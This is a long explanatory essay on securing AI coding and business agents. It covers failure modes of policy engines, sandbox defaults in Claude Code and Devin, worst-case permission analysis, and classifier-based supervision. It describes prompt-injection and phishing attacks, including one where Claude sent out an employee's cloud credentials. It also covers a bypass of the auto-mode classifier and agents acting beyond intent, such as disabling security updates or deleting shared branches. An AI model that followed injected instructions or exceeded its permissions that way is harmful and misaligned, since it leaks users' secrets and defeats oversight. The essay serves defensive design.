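Refusing does less harm than continuing once attackers trigger the failure for about nine of the 1,000 harmful requests. Making the engine more reliable strengthens the case for refusing, because accidental failures become rarer, so each remaining failure is more likely to be caused by an attack.

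The rule also explains the disagreement over certificates. Hall's argument holds if failures are unrelated to attacks, as in the first row. Langley's attacker belongs in the last row. H is usually small for Cloudflare's bot scores, because a bot that slips through for an hour may only copy some pages, and D is large for a shop that can't serve its customers. H can be very large for access to private applications.

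D is the hardest quantity to estimate. A single refusal may cost $5, but refusing everybody at once can cost far more than $5 each, especially if the people refused include those who could repair the fault. D should also include the chance that someone removes the control. Suppose one wrongful refusal in 100 leads an administrator to switch the engine off for the next 10,000 requests. At 50 cents of expected harm per request, that adds $5,000, or an average of $50 per wrongful refusal. D rises to $55 and the threshold to about 1 in 900, which would make failing open slightly cheaper even in the table's second row. The figure of one in 100 is invented, and the result is sensitive to it, but the calculation shows how to account for people disabling controls.

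### Falling back on an earlier policy

A designer can often avoid choosing between failing open and failing closed by keeping a last-known-good policy. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale" and reported in 2026 that it had made it the first resort for products critical to serving traffic. If the software can't read a new configuration file, it rejects the file and keeps using the old one. It fails open or closed only when it has no usable old file, and Cloudflare has decided in advance which it will do in each case. For bot scores, Cloudflare chose to fail open.

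Browsers have moved in a similar direction by downloading revocations ahead of time. Chrome began to receive a short list of important revocations through its update system. An attacker can still block the updates, but has to keep blocking them from the moment of revocation, whereas defeating a live check takes only a few seconds of interference. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes a more complete version for Firefox, which stores all revocations on the user's computer and, according to Mozilla, needs about 300 kilobytes of updates a day. The browser can then reject a revoked certificate without waiting for a server to reply, which brings it closer to the aim in Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* of hard-fail "to the greatest extent possible".

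An old copy may be out of date, and an attacker may be able to exploit that. Langley described one such attack on certificates. A website can itself supply the certificate authority's answer about whether its certificate has been revoked, and each answer stays valid for several days. An attacker with a stolen key can save an answer from before the revocation and keep presenting it until it expires.

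A stale copy may also do no harm for a while and then fail suddenly. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) reproduces a report on a Google network that lost contact with its control system on 18 July 2025. The network failed open as designed, and at 07:39 customers had noticed nothing. Eleven minutes later the network's layout changed. Traffic began to take poor routes, some links became congested, and customers lost data.

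An expiry date limits this risk. Langley suggested in 2011 that certificates should last only a few days, so that an authority could revoke one by not renewing it. A six-hour fault at the authority would then hardly matter, although one lasting days would. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, now offers certificates that last six days. They renew about every two and a half days, and mySites.guru (2026) warns that even a 12-hour outage there uses up a meaningful part of the remaining margin. Let's Encrypt has also stopped answering live revocation queries, though its *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025) gives privacy as the main reason.

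The expiry date on an agent's cached policy determines how long the organisation can keep working during an outage and how long an attacker can benefit from blocking updates. A copy that lasts a week keeps people working through most faults, but it also lets an attacker who blocks updates stop a new ban from taking effect for up to a week. An organisation could set different limits for different actions, for example letting an agent read files under a week-old policy but requiring one from the past hour before it sends money.

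### Emergency actions and redundancy

Stopping is not always safe for a machine that moves. A delivery robot that halts in a doorway may block it, and one carrying medicine may arrive too late. One answer is to authorise a small set of emergency actions in advance, so that the machine can still act sensibly when it cannot get a new decision.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) applies part of this idea to robots that take their plans from a language model. Before the robot starts, an operator signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and limits, and an expiry time. Ordinary code checks each proposed action against the mission, and a separate gate checks whether the action is physically safe. The robot acts only if both checks pass. If a field in the proposal is missing or ambiguous, the system rejects the action or asks for clarification.

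The operator can also sign alternatives in advance, such as a second corridor or a substitute container, so that one obstacle doesn't have to end the mission. An emergency controller is in the trusted part of the system with the two gates, and the language model has no authority over it. This separation matters because attackers can fake emergencies. Chepuri and Srivastava count as attacks both false warnings that keep a robot stopped and false orders to wait or return to base. Emergency actions therefore need to do little harm if an attacker triggers them.

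In 240 trials, attackers tried to change the mission through text that the model read. The model adopted the change 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. The trials involved no robot or simulator, so they are evidence that the gate refuses correctly, but they don't show how well a robot would recover after a refusal.

A coding agent's emergency actions could be limited to saving its work and alerting a person. Cloudflare has similarly prepared backup ways for its staff to get authorisation for 18 key services. More than 200 people practised using its emergency procedures in April 2026.

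Redundancy is another way to keep a system running. If two engines each fail on one request in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, both fail on about one in a million. But Google had a separate copy of Service Control in every region, and the same faulty record crashed them all. Running different software side by side gives better protection. In November, Cloudflare's newer traffic software crashed while the older version kept running but produced bad scores. In December, the older version crashed and the newer one, written in a stricter programming language, did not. Cloudflare was running both only because it had not finished moving customers to the newer version, and few organisations would want to maintain two versions of everything.

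Releasing a new configuration gradually is a less resource-intensive form of redundancy, because most machines still have the old one if the new one is faulty. Cloudflare now does this for most internal configuration changes and reverses them automatically when error rates rise. However, gradual release delays urgent updates. Cloudflare had sent out bot-detection updates instantly because attackers change their methods quickly, and an organisation that has just discovered a dangerous command will want to ban it for every agent at once.

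### Defaults in Claude Code and Devin

Claude Code largely leaves administrators to decide whether it keeps running when a control fails. By default it favours keeping developers working, but organisations can choose stricter settings.

| What fails | Default | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the organisation's settings, with no saved copy | Start without them and show a warning | `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`: exit |
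| Fetching the settings, with a saved copy | Start with the saved copy and show a warning | `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`: exit |
| Starting the sandbox | Show a warning and run commands without it | `failIfUnavailable`: do not start |

Protection is weakest the first time Claude Code launches on a machine, because it has no saved settings to use. If the developer signs in at startup, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the settings. If they haven't arrived by then, or if the developer was already signed in, it opens the session while still fetching them. Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves a brief period before the restrictions take effect.

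On later launches, Claude Code immediately applies the saved copy, except for values such as network proxies, server addresses and login credentials, which it holds back until the server confirms them. A bad value of this kind could redirect or intercept the fetch meant to replace it. Anthropic can also require an organisation's settings before a session starts, in which case Claude Code needs either the settings or a recent saved copy.

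With `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` turned on, Claude Code waits at startup for a fresh copy of its remote settings. It saves this requirement with the other settings, so later launches enforce it too. A machine that has never received the settings lacks the requirement, and an administrator who wants to close that gap must install it on the machine. While the requirement is in force, a network fault between the office and Anthropic's servers stops everyone in the office from starting the program.

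The sign-in commands are exempt from this check. The fetch may have failed because the developer's login has expired, and if Claude Code blocked the sign-in command, the developer could not fix the problem. Cloudflare's customers were caught in this kind of loop when their login page depended on a service that was down.

The stricter setting applies only at startup, and the hourly refresh during a session fails open. The setting also does not block sessions that never fetch the central settings, and a developer can start such a session by configuring the program to use another model provider. Anthropic describes centrally delivered settings as a control on the user's own machine and "not a security boundary".

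Claude Code handles errors inside a policy more strictly than a missing policy. If a policy file on the machine is malformed, the program does not start. If it can't read a list of bans, it also does not grant the permissions written beside that list, according to Anthropic. But an empty file counts as a valid policy with no rules. And if the operating system denies access to the file and no other policy from an administrator is available, sessions start without the file's rules.

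The sandbox can fail to start on a Linux machine that lacks the necessary packages or on Windows, where it works only inside a Linux environment. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* recommends `failIfUnavailable` for organisations that rely on the sandbox as a security requirement. A separate default lets the agent ask to retry a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside, and administrators can turn that off too.

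Anthropic's Claude Code treats most unreadable on-off sandbox settings as if the administrator had chosen the strictest value. It makes an exception for `failIfUnavailable`, ignoring an unreadable value so that one typing error can't stop sessions across a whole organisation. But the same error can leave agents running without a sandbox on machines where the sandbox fails to start.

The command-line tool for Devin, Cognition's coding agent, takes the opposite approach. If the user or the organisation has asked for the sandbox and it can't start, the tool won't run. According to Devin's documentation, this ensures that nobody's security choice is "silently bypassed". The sandbox is optional by default, but an administrator can require it for everyone.

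Requiring Devin's sandbox mainly hurts Windows users, because the sandbox does not support Windows. They can't run the tool until the sandbox supports Windows or an administrator makes it optional again. The requirement covers the whole organisation, so relaxing it for a few Windows users would also let everyone else work without a sandbox.

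## The case for planning as if the agent were the attacker

Even when the sandbox starts properly and the policy engine answers on time, an agent can still do anything its permissions allow, which can be enough to cause serious harm. An attacker may deceive it through prompt injection, it may make a mistake such as misreading an ambiguous request, or it may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or takes shortcuts that nobody intended. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. The directorate (2026) saw the same kind of risk in a news report of an assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking classes for its user.

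Assuming a breach lets a designer work out the worst reachable outcome without estimating the agent's intentions, because the limit on harm is the same whether the agent is deceived, mistaken or misaligned. If the agent's key allows refunds of up to $200, the agent can't issue one for $2,000, whatever its reason for trying. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise advises companies to use controls that still work when agents are "mistaken or misaligned". FORGE, the monitor built by Palumbo and colleagues, follows the same approach. If an agent reads a document containing hidden instructions and then tries to send an email, FORGE needs information about what the agent had read, but not about why it tried to send the email.

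The argument doesn't depend on agents being malicious. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) assumes that they are "benign but fallible" and still traces the risk to tools with more authority than the task needs. However, the paper also assumes that the software enforcing permissions works as designed. An agent that can exploit a flaw in that software may exceed its permissions.

David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, he compares it with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers learned to prevent this by sending the commands and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C points out that a language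 model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, including the developer's instructions and the attacker's. Designers might therefore give up on making the agent itself trustworthy, and David C thinks they should judge the impact of prompt injection by what would happen if an attacker could use the agent's tools directly.

### Working out what the agent can reach

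The method begins by listing which operations the agent is permitted to perform, on what, how often, up to what amount and for how long. An entry such as "can use email" is too vague, because an assistant that can write to one person's inbox is much less dangerous than one that can write to any inbox in the company.

The threat model should include permissions that nobody deliberately gave the agent. Many agents can install skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), these scripts often run directly on the user's computer with all the privileges of the program that started them. They can read the files where developers commonly keep passwords and cloud keys, even if the job doesn't require them.

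The designer then adds whatever the agent could gain by using these permissions. A password it can read gives it access to the account it protects. A file it can change gives it some control over any program that runs the file or trusts its contents. Each addition may expose more secrets and files, so the designer repeats the step until nothing new appears.

```
reachable = the agent's permissions, including inherited ones

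repeat:
    previous = copy of reachable
    for each secret the agent can read using reachable:
        add every permission the secret unlocks
    for each file the agent can write using reachable:
        add the permissions of every program
            that runs or trusts the file
until reachable == previous
```

The loop must end if the system has a finite number of permissions, because each round either adds at least one or stops. Suppose a coding agent can read and write the files in one code repository, and nothing else. The list might grow like this:

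| Round | Newly reachable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | One code repository | The company gave the agent access |
| 1 | A customer database | A file in the repository contains the password |
| 1 | The build server | It runs a script from the repository after every change |
| 2 | The live website | The build server holds the key for publishing to it |
| 3 | Nothing | The loop ends |

The agent could damage more than the one repository in the first row. Its policy file also needs checking, because an agent that can rewrite its own rules can give itself any permission they withhold. Palumbo and colleagues exclude this case from FORGE's guarantees.

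In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro (2003) distinguish permission, which covers what a program can do directly, from authority, which also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. If Alice can read a password file and is willing to send Bob copies, Bob has authority to read the file but not permission. A designer who looks only at permissions and assumes that every program will cooperate with the attacker gets a safe but pessimistic estimate. It can show that Bob will never get the file, but if it doesn't, it shows only that he might.

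The designer can improve the estimate by considering how particular programs behave. If the build server publishes nothing until a person has reviewed the change, the agent can't reach the live website by itself. The estimate then depends on the build server enforcing that rule even when the review system is down.

### Ranking the outcomes and reducing them

The most harmful outcomes often come from combining permissions that look harmless separately. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a series of individually authorised tool calls whose combined effect goes beyond what anyone meant to authorise. A control that checks one call at a time can't detect it. For example, one of the six threats listed in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) is an agent reading data it is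 allowed to see, then leaking it through a tool that can send data out.

Checking combinations of permissions is a lot of work. Twenty permissions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before considering the order in which an agent might use them. A practical first step is to check every pair that joins a source of sensitive data to a way of sending data out. OpenAI also warns about giving an agent both a command line and unrestricted network access, because the agent can use them to get around controls on its other tools.

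The designer then ranks the outcomes by how much harm they would do and how hard they would be to reverse. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how agents receive permissions, scores the risk of an action as

R = max(c, i, s),

where c is the confidentiality of the data, i is how irreversible the action is, and s is how far its effects could spread. Taking the maximum prevents two low scores from hiding a high one. An action that scores 0.1 for confidentiality, 0.9 for irreversibility and 0.1 for spread has a risk of 0.9, whereas the average would be only about 0.37.

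Some harms have no obvious score. OpenAI describes an agent that pays invoices and notices that a software subscription is about to lapse. Its limits allow the supplier and the amount, but renewing would also commit the company to a contract. A ranking based on the largest possible payment would miss that commitment.

The designer starts with the worst outcome and either removes a permission that makes it possible or requires an independent decision before the agent can use that permission. Permissions that the agent never uses are the easiest to remove. The designer may also be able to hide a secret from an agent that needs to use it. *CapSeal* (2026) presents a system in which a separate program uses the secret on the agent's behalf. An attacker who controls the agent can still request actions through that program, but can't copy the secret and use it elsewhere.

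A decision is independent only if the agent can't make it or avoid it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that designers or operators, never the agent, should choose which actions need human approval. OpenAI recommends placing each limit close to the effect it controls, so the payment system itself should enforce payment limits. OpenAI also considers a second model's review useful advice, but not enough to prevent an action that must never happen automatically.

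Removing an agent's permissions can prevent it from doing legitimate work. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the aim as the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its job. But strict limits can also allow an agent more freedom. The same paper cites OpenAI's Codex, which has a mode for working without step-by-step approval because its sandbox limits the damage it can do.

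### A worked example

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer complaints. The agent can issue refunds of up to $200 each, at a rate of up to 60 an hour, using a key that is valid for eight hours. It can also read all 40,000 customer records and send email to any address. If an attacker controls the agent for as long as the key is valid, the most it can refund is

$200 × 60 × 8 = $96,000.

The agent can also email all 40,000 records to the attacker. The shop may recover some of the money, but it can't make the records secret again, so disclosure probably ranks first.

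The $96,000 figure counts 480 refunds of $200 each, whether or not an attacker could find that many orders worth $200. The designer can calculate a lower figure if the payment system blocks refunds larger than what the customer paid, but not if the shop merely expects the agent to check the price.

The shop now adds three limits. The payment system stops issuing refunds after $2,000 a day, the database returns only the record of the customer whose ticket is open, and a person must approve any email to an address outside the company.

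| Permission | Worst case before | Worst case after |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing refunds | $96,000 | $2,000 a day |
| Reading records | All 40,000 | One for each open ticket |
| Sending email | All 40,000 records go to an outsider | No record leaves by email without a person's approval |

The possible loss from refunds falls by about 98%. But if the cap resets at midnight and the shop issues a key at 8 p.m., the agent can refund $2,000 before midnight and another $2,000 afterwards. A cap on refunds in any 24-hour period would prevent this. Either kind of cap still lets an attacker use up the day's refunds and leave honest customers waiting.

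The limit on records depends on the link between tickets and customers. If the agent can edit the customer number on a ticket, it can enter each number in turn and read all 40,000 records. Repeating the second step of the method would show the designer that the database relies on a field the agent can write.

Another hidden permission could make the original $96,000 an underestimate. If the agent can read the password the shop uses to issue new keys, the eight-hour limit has no effect, and without the daily cap the agent could refund $288,000 a day until somebody noticed. Stopping the agent might not be enough. OpenAI warns that ending a task doesn't necessarily cancel a key already in use elsewhere. If the attacker copied an ordinary eight-hour key and the shop stopped the agent after one hour without cancelling the key, the attacker could still refund up to $84,000.

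Email approval could require the most work of the three limits, since nearly all of the shop's customers have outside addresses. At 30 replies an hour, a reviewer would have 240 emails to approve in eight hours and might stop reading them carefully. The shop could let the agent send a few fixed messages to the address on the open ticket without approval, and have the reviewer check only emails that the agent writes itself.

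### OpenAI's three measures

OpenAI's guide offers three measures for comparing agents and deciding where they need stronger controls. The reachable surface is all the data and systems an agent can access, the operations it can perform on them, and the places it can send information. The effective blast radius is the blast radius after accounting for every enforced limit. The maximum completed effect is the worst result the agent can cause before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

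For the refund agent, the measures might look like this:

| Measure | Before the limits | After the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | All records, the refund system and any email address | The open ticket's record, the refund system, internal addresses, and outside addresses through a reviewer |
| Effective blast radius | $96,000 and disclosure of every record | $2,000 a day, and disclosure of any record in an email that the reviewer wrongly approves |
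| Maximum completed effect | $96,000 and disclosure of every record | $2,000 a day, with no outside email |

Before the limits are applied, the effective blast radius and the maximum completed effect are the same because nothing interrupts the agent. Afterwards they differ because the maximum completed effect covers only what the agent can do alone. It excludes an email that someone has to approve, but the blast radius includes the harm that email could do, since a reviewer could approve it by mistake. A company that reported only the maximum completed effect would be assuming that its reviewers never make mistakes.

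OpenAI uses a similar agent to show that an approval step controls only the action being approved. The agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. By then the agent has read the sensitive records and may have another permitted way to disclose them. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what the agent can read and what it can send.

The guide is less clear about whether likelihood should affect the blast radius. In one place it defines the measure as the harm "still possible" after controls, and in another as the "plausible" scope and severity of harm. Under the second definition, a company could leave out an outcome it considered far-fetched. Only the first matches the method's aim of finding the worst outcome without judging how the agent is likely to behave.

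### The confused deputy

An attacker can misuse an agent's permissions without having any of them. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run, could name a file for its debugging information. The compiler also kept statistics about its own use, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory.

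Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to save the debugging information there. The user presumably had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy argued that the code for saving debugging information was correct when it was written. It became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission, which is a reason to examine an agent's permissions even if nobody has found a bug. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both the user and Tymshare, with authority from each, and had no way to specify which authority it was using.

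Tymshare first tried letting the compiler choose between the two kinds of authority, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a name. The user had no capability for the billing file, so could not have given one to the compiler.

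An agent can be a confused deputy too. A customer of the online shop has no right to read other people's records, but can write a message asking the agent for them. David C calls agents "inherently confusable" and considers them harder to fix than Hardy's compiler, because a language model can't reliably separate one party's instructions from another's. The article recommends a rule that emerged from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

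This rule would justify showing the refund agent only the record of the customer whose message it is reading. Applied strictly, it would also stop the agent from issuing refunds, since customers can't issue refunds themselves. The $2,000 cap is a compromise that keeps the agent useful at the risk of a limited loss.

Some recent systems apply Hardy's solution to agents. *AgentCap* (2026) gives an agent capabilities that are valid only for the current request, and a gateway outside the model checks them before any tool runs. With this system, attacks succeeded less often against every model tested on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two prompt injection benchmarks, and none succeeded against GPT-5.4. These results don't establish the worst outcome of an attack that gets through, which still depends on the permissions each request carries.

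### Comparison with STRIDE and attack trees

Threat modelling usually starts from what an attacker might try. In *The threats to our products* (1999), Kohnfelder and Garg introduced STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat for Microsoft's product teams to consider:

- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else
- tampering with data
- repudiation, or acting without leaving proof of who was responsible
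- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining permissions that one should not have

Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* describes a later version for people who aren't security experts. They draw a diagram of how data moves through a product and consider the threats to each part.

STRIDE would help the online shop find problems that the permission method leaves out, such as an attacker impersonating a customer or flooding the complaints form so that nobody else could use it. But an agent that issues 480 permitted refunds has not impersonated anyone or gained any new privileges. An analyst could classify the refunds as tampering, since Kohnfelder and Garg's description includes making a trusted program change data improperly, but would not learn from that category that the shop could lose $96,000.

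Kohnfelder and Garg discussed the misuse of legitimate privileges separately, under the heading "Beyond the basic threats". They thought software could do very little to protect a system from a rogue administrator. An agent is easier to restrict than an administrator, because it can often do its job without most of its permissions.

In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, the security consultant Christian Schneider reports that architects who apply STRIDE to agents tend to find familiar threats and miss attacks that take several steps. This is one consultant's experience, though, and Kohnfelder and Garg did warn that one minor break-in can lead to another. OpenAI recommends using STRIDE as well as its own three measures.

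An attack tree starts with a particular goal at the top and lists the ways to achieve it underneath. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) uses the example of opening a safe, which an attacker could do by picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination, among other ways. The analyst breaks each of these into smaller steps and estimates their cost. When any one of several steps would be enough, the analyst uses the lowest cost, and when the attacker needs all of them, the analyst adds the costs together.

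In one version of Schneier's example, the cheapest attack is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. Paying that person more might raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, but the attacker would then switch to threats, which cost $60,000. The tree therefore shows how much a defence raises the cost of attack before the attacker changes methods, which a list of permissions can't show. But the analyst has to know what attackers can afford and what risks they will take, and Schneier acknowledged that people may forget an attack.

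| | Permission method | STRIDE | Attack trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | What the agent can do | The parts of the system and six kinds of threat | An attacker's goal |
| Requires | A complete list of permissions, secrets and programs that trust the agent's files | A diagram of how data moves | Knowledge of attackers and their costs |
| Produces | The worst outcomes and the limits on them | Threats to each part | Ways to reach the goal, which the analyst can compare |
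| Can miss | How an attack begins, and attacks that bypass the agent | Harm from permissions used as granted | Goals and methods that nobody thought of |

The permission method can supply the goals for attack trees. According to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), every method based on threat trees begins with an event that the analyst fears. Analysts won't draw a tree for an event they haven't thought of, but listing what the agent can reach may reveal it.

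For the online shop, one tree could start from the disclosure of customer records. With the three limits in place, the attacker might try to persuade the reviewer to approve an email, or have the agent send a record to an internal address that forwards mail automatically. The shop could compare how hard each attack is, and might find that turning off automatic forwarding protects the records more cheaply than hiring a second reviewer.

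## The case for supervising behaviour and weighing likelihood

Planning as if the agent were the attacker ignores how likely an attack is to succeed. Two agents with the same permissions can cause the same worst outcome, even if one follows hidden instructions half the time and the other almost never does. A company that considered only the worst outcome would have no reason to prefer the second agent, or to pay for training that made the first more reliable.

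Risk is usually understood as the likelihood of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do, so halving either one halves the risk. Before the online shop added any limits, its agent could refund up to $96,000 in an eight-hour shift. If an attacker gained control of the agent in one shift in 10,000, the expected loss from refunds would be $9.60 a shift, and a person hired to check refunds would probably cost more than that in the first hour. If the attacker succeeded in one shift in 100, the expected loss would be $960 a shift, and the reviewer would be well worth the cost. The shop can't decide whether to hire a reviewer from the worst outcome alone, because it is $96,000 in both cases.

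Expected losses are a poor guide when a single failure would be ruinous. If disclosing all 40,000 customer records would close the shop for good, 9,999 shifts without incident do not make up for it. But most of what an agent can do is less serious, and a designer who treats every permission as potentially ruinous will block a lot of useful work.

Anthropic has changed its decisions as failures became less likely. It wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) that a year earlier it would have rejected out of hand the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine. The possible damage has grown, but training and safeguards have made failures rarer, and doing without agents now means giving up more. A rule based only on the worst outcome would still forbid the access. Anthropic does sometimes base a decision on the possible damage,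 however. In April 2026 it judged the possible damage from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too great for release.

A permission also allows bad uses of an action along with good ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's log of incidents, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, but the user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own machine. An administrator could ban the agent from deleting shared branches, but then it couldn't help a user who did want them gone. To tell the two cases apart, someone or something has to compare the action with what the user asked for.

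### Do people read what they approve?

The user is the obvious person to make that comparison. Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of 100 requests are safe, a careful reviewer will approve 97 of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably are for safe, routine commands. It still suspects that many users approve commands by reflex, because users push back much more on the plans that Claude presents to them, rejecting 39%. That comparison is weak, since a user can reject a plan as a matter of taste. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts,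 and about half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules to approve some commands automatically, which are stronger signs of impatience.

Anthropic tested the suspicion directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The published totals imply this breakdown:

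| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

Developers protecting their own work might do better than 13.6%, because the testers had little to lose in a test environment. But testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The stakes were equally low in both cases, so the number of prompts itself seems to wear people down. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

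People may be better at supervising an agent's general direction than its individual steps. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. Anthropic doubts that interrupting agents will be enough as they write more complicated commands and work in groups, since the user has to notice that an agent is going wrong before stopping it.

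### How often the classifier is wrong

Blocking every action would have scored 100% in the tester study, so the classifier's performance on harmless actions matters too. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check. The classifier, a separate model, decides whether to allow most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue the classifier into approving an action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier.

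The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions that the first has flagged. Anthropic measured both on three sets of actions:

| Test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Wrongly allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
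| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Wrongly allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 810 wrongful refusals in every 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most realistic of the miss rates because it comes from actions Claude actually attempted. It is also the least certain, because it is based on only 52 cases and has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

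In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed change without saying that the agent may overwrite the project's shared history. A classifier is supposed to improve on a list of permissions by judging consent, so these errors occur where its advantage should be greatest.

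Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping the prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August, but still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Data from real use also support the classifier, though less conclusively than the tester study. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred one over the other. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic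 strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, including on a set that Apollo had kept back.

Training the agent itself can lower the likelihood of harm before any classifier is involved. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt. When they could make 100 attempts and adapt each one to the results so far, they succeeded about 5–6% of the time. Persistence alone could explain the increase. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one of 100 would work is

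1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%,

which is somewhat higher than the measured rate. The single-attempt figure suits an agent that meets a malicious web page by chance. A company whose agent reads email from strangers should plan for the higher one, since an attacker can keep writing.

Newer models did better still in tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three newer Claude models using auto mode. Even without auto mode or other added safeguards, the average success rate was 0.09%. But the testers had optimised the attacks against Opus 4.7, so the results don't show how the newer models would fare against an attacker who had studied them. An outside researcher later got past the classifier, as Willison reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). Anthropic had already described auto mode as one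 layer inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one".

### The phishing exercise

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested what would happen if the harmful instructions came from the user. The researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, in what looked like an ordinary request for help from a colleague. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step told Claude to read the file containing the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

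Defences based on behaviour had little to detect here, because they look for actions that depart from what the user wants, and the user had typed the instruction. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the script too. An approval prompt would in theory lower the maximum completed effect, but it might not have helped either, because the user would have been approving an action they had just requested.

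Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the attack. If the sandbox had kept the credentials file out of reach, or the network controls had blocked the outgoing request, the attack would have failed regardless of what Claude or the employee believed. Such limits can also have gaps, such as an approved address that also accepts uploads to an attacker's account.

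The 24 out of 25 figure measures how reliably one prompt worked, not how often employees fall for such emails. But it shows a problem with using a single number for likelihood. Claude's chance of doing what the attacker wanted was 96% with this prompt, while a later model's was about 0.1% for one attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark. Attackers choose their method, so what matters is the success rate of the best method available to them, which may be untested.

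Anthropic has since tried to close this gap in the classifier as well. Auto mode's classifier is now designed never to approve sending secrets or code to outsiders, even if the user asks. This makes the user's apparent consent irrelevant, as a network limit would. The classifier must still recognise that an action sends out secrets, which a network limit doesn't need to do, so the rule makes a leak less likely but can't rule it out.

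Strict limits can also make supervision easier. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox made safe. If long runs of prompts tire people, as the tester study suggests, fewer prompts should help them pay attention to each one.

### Likelihood as models improve

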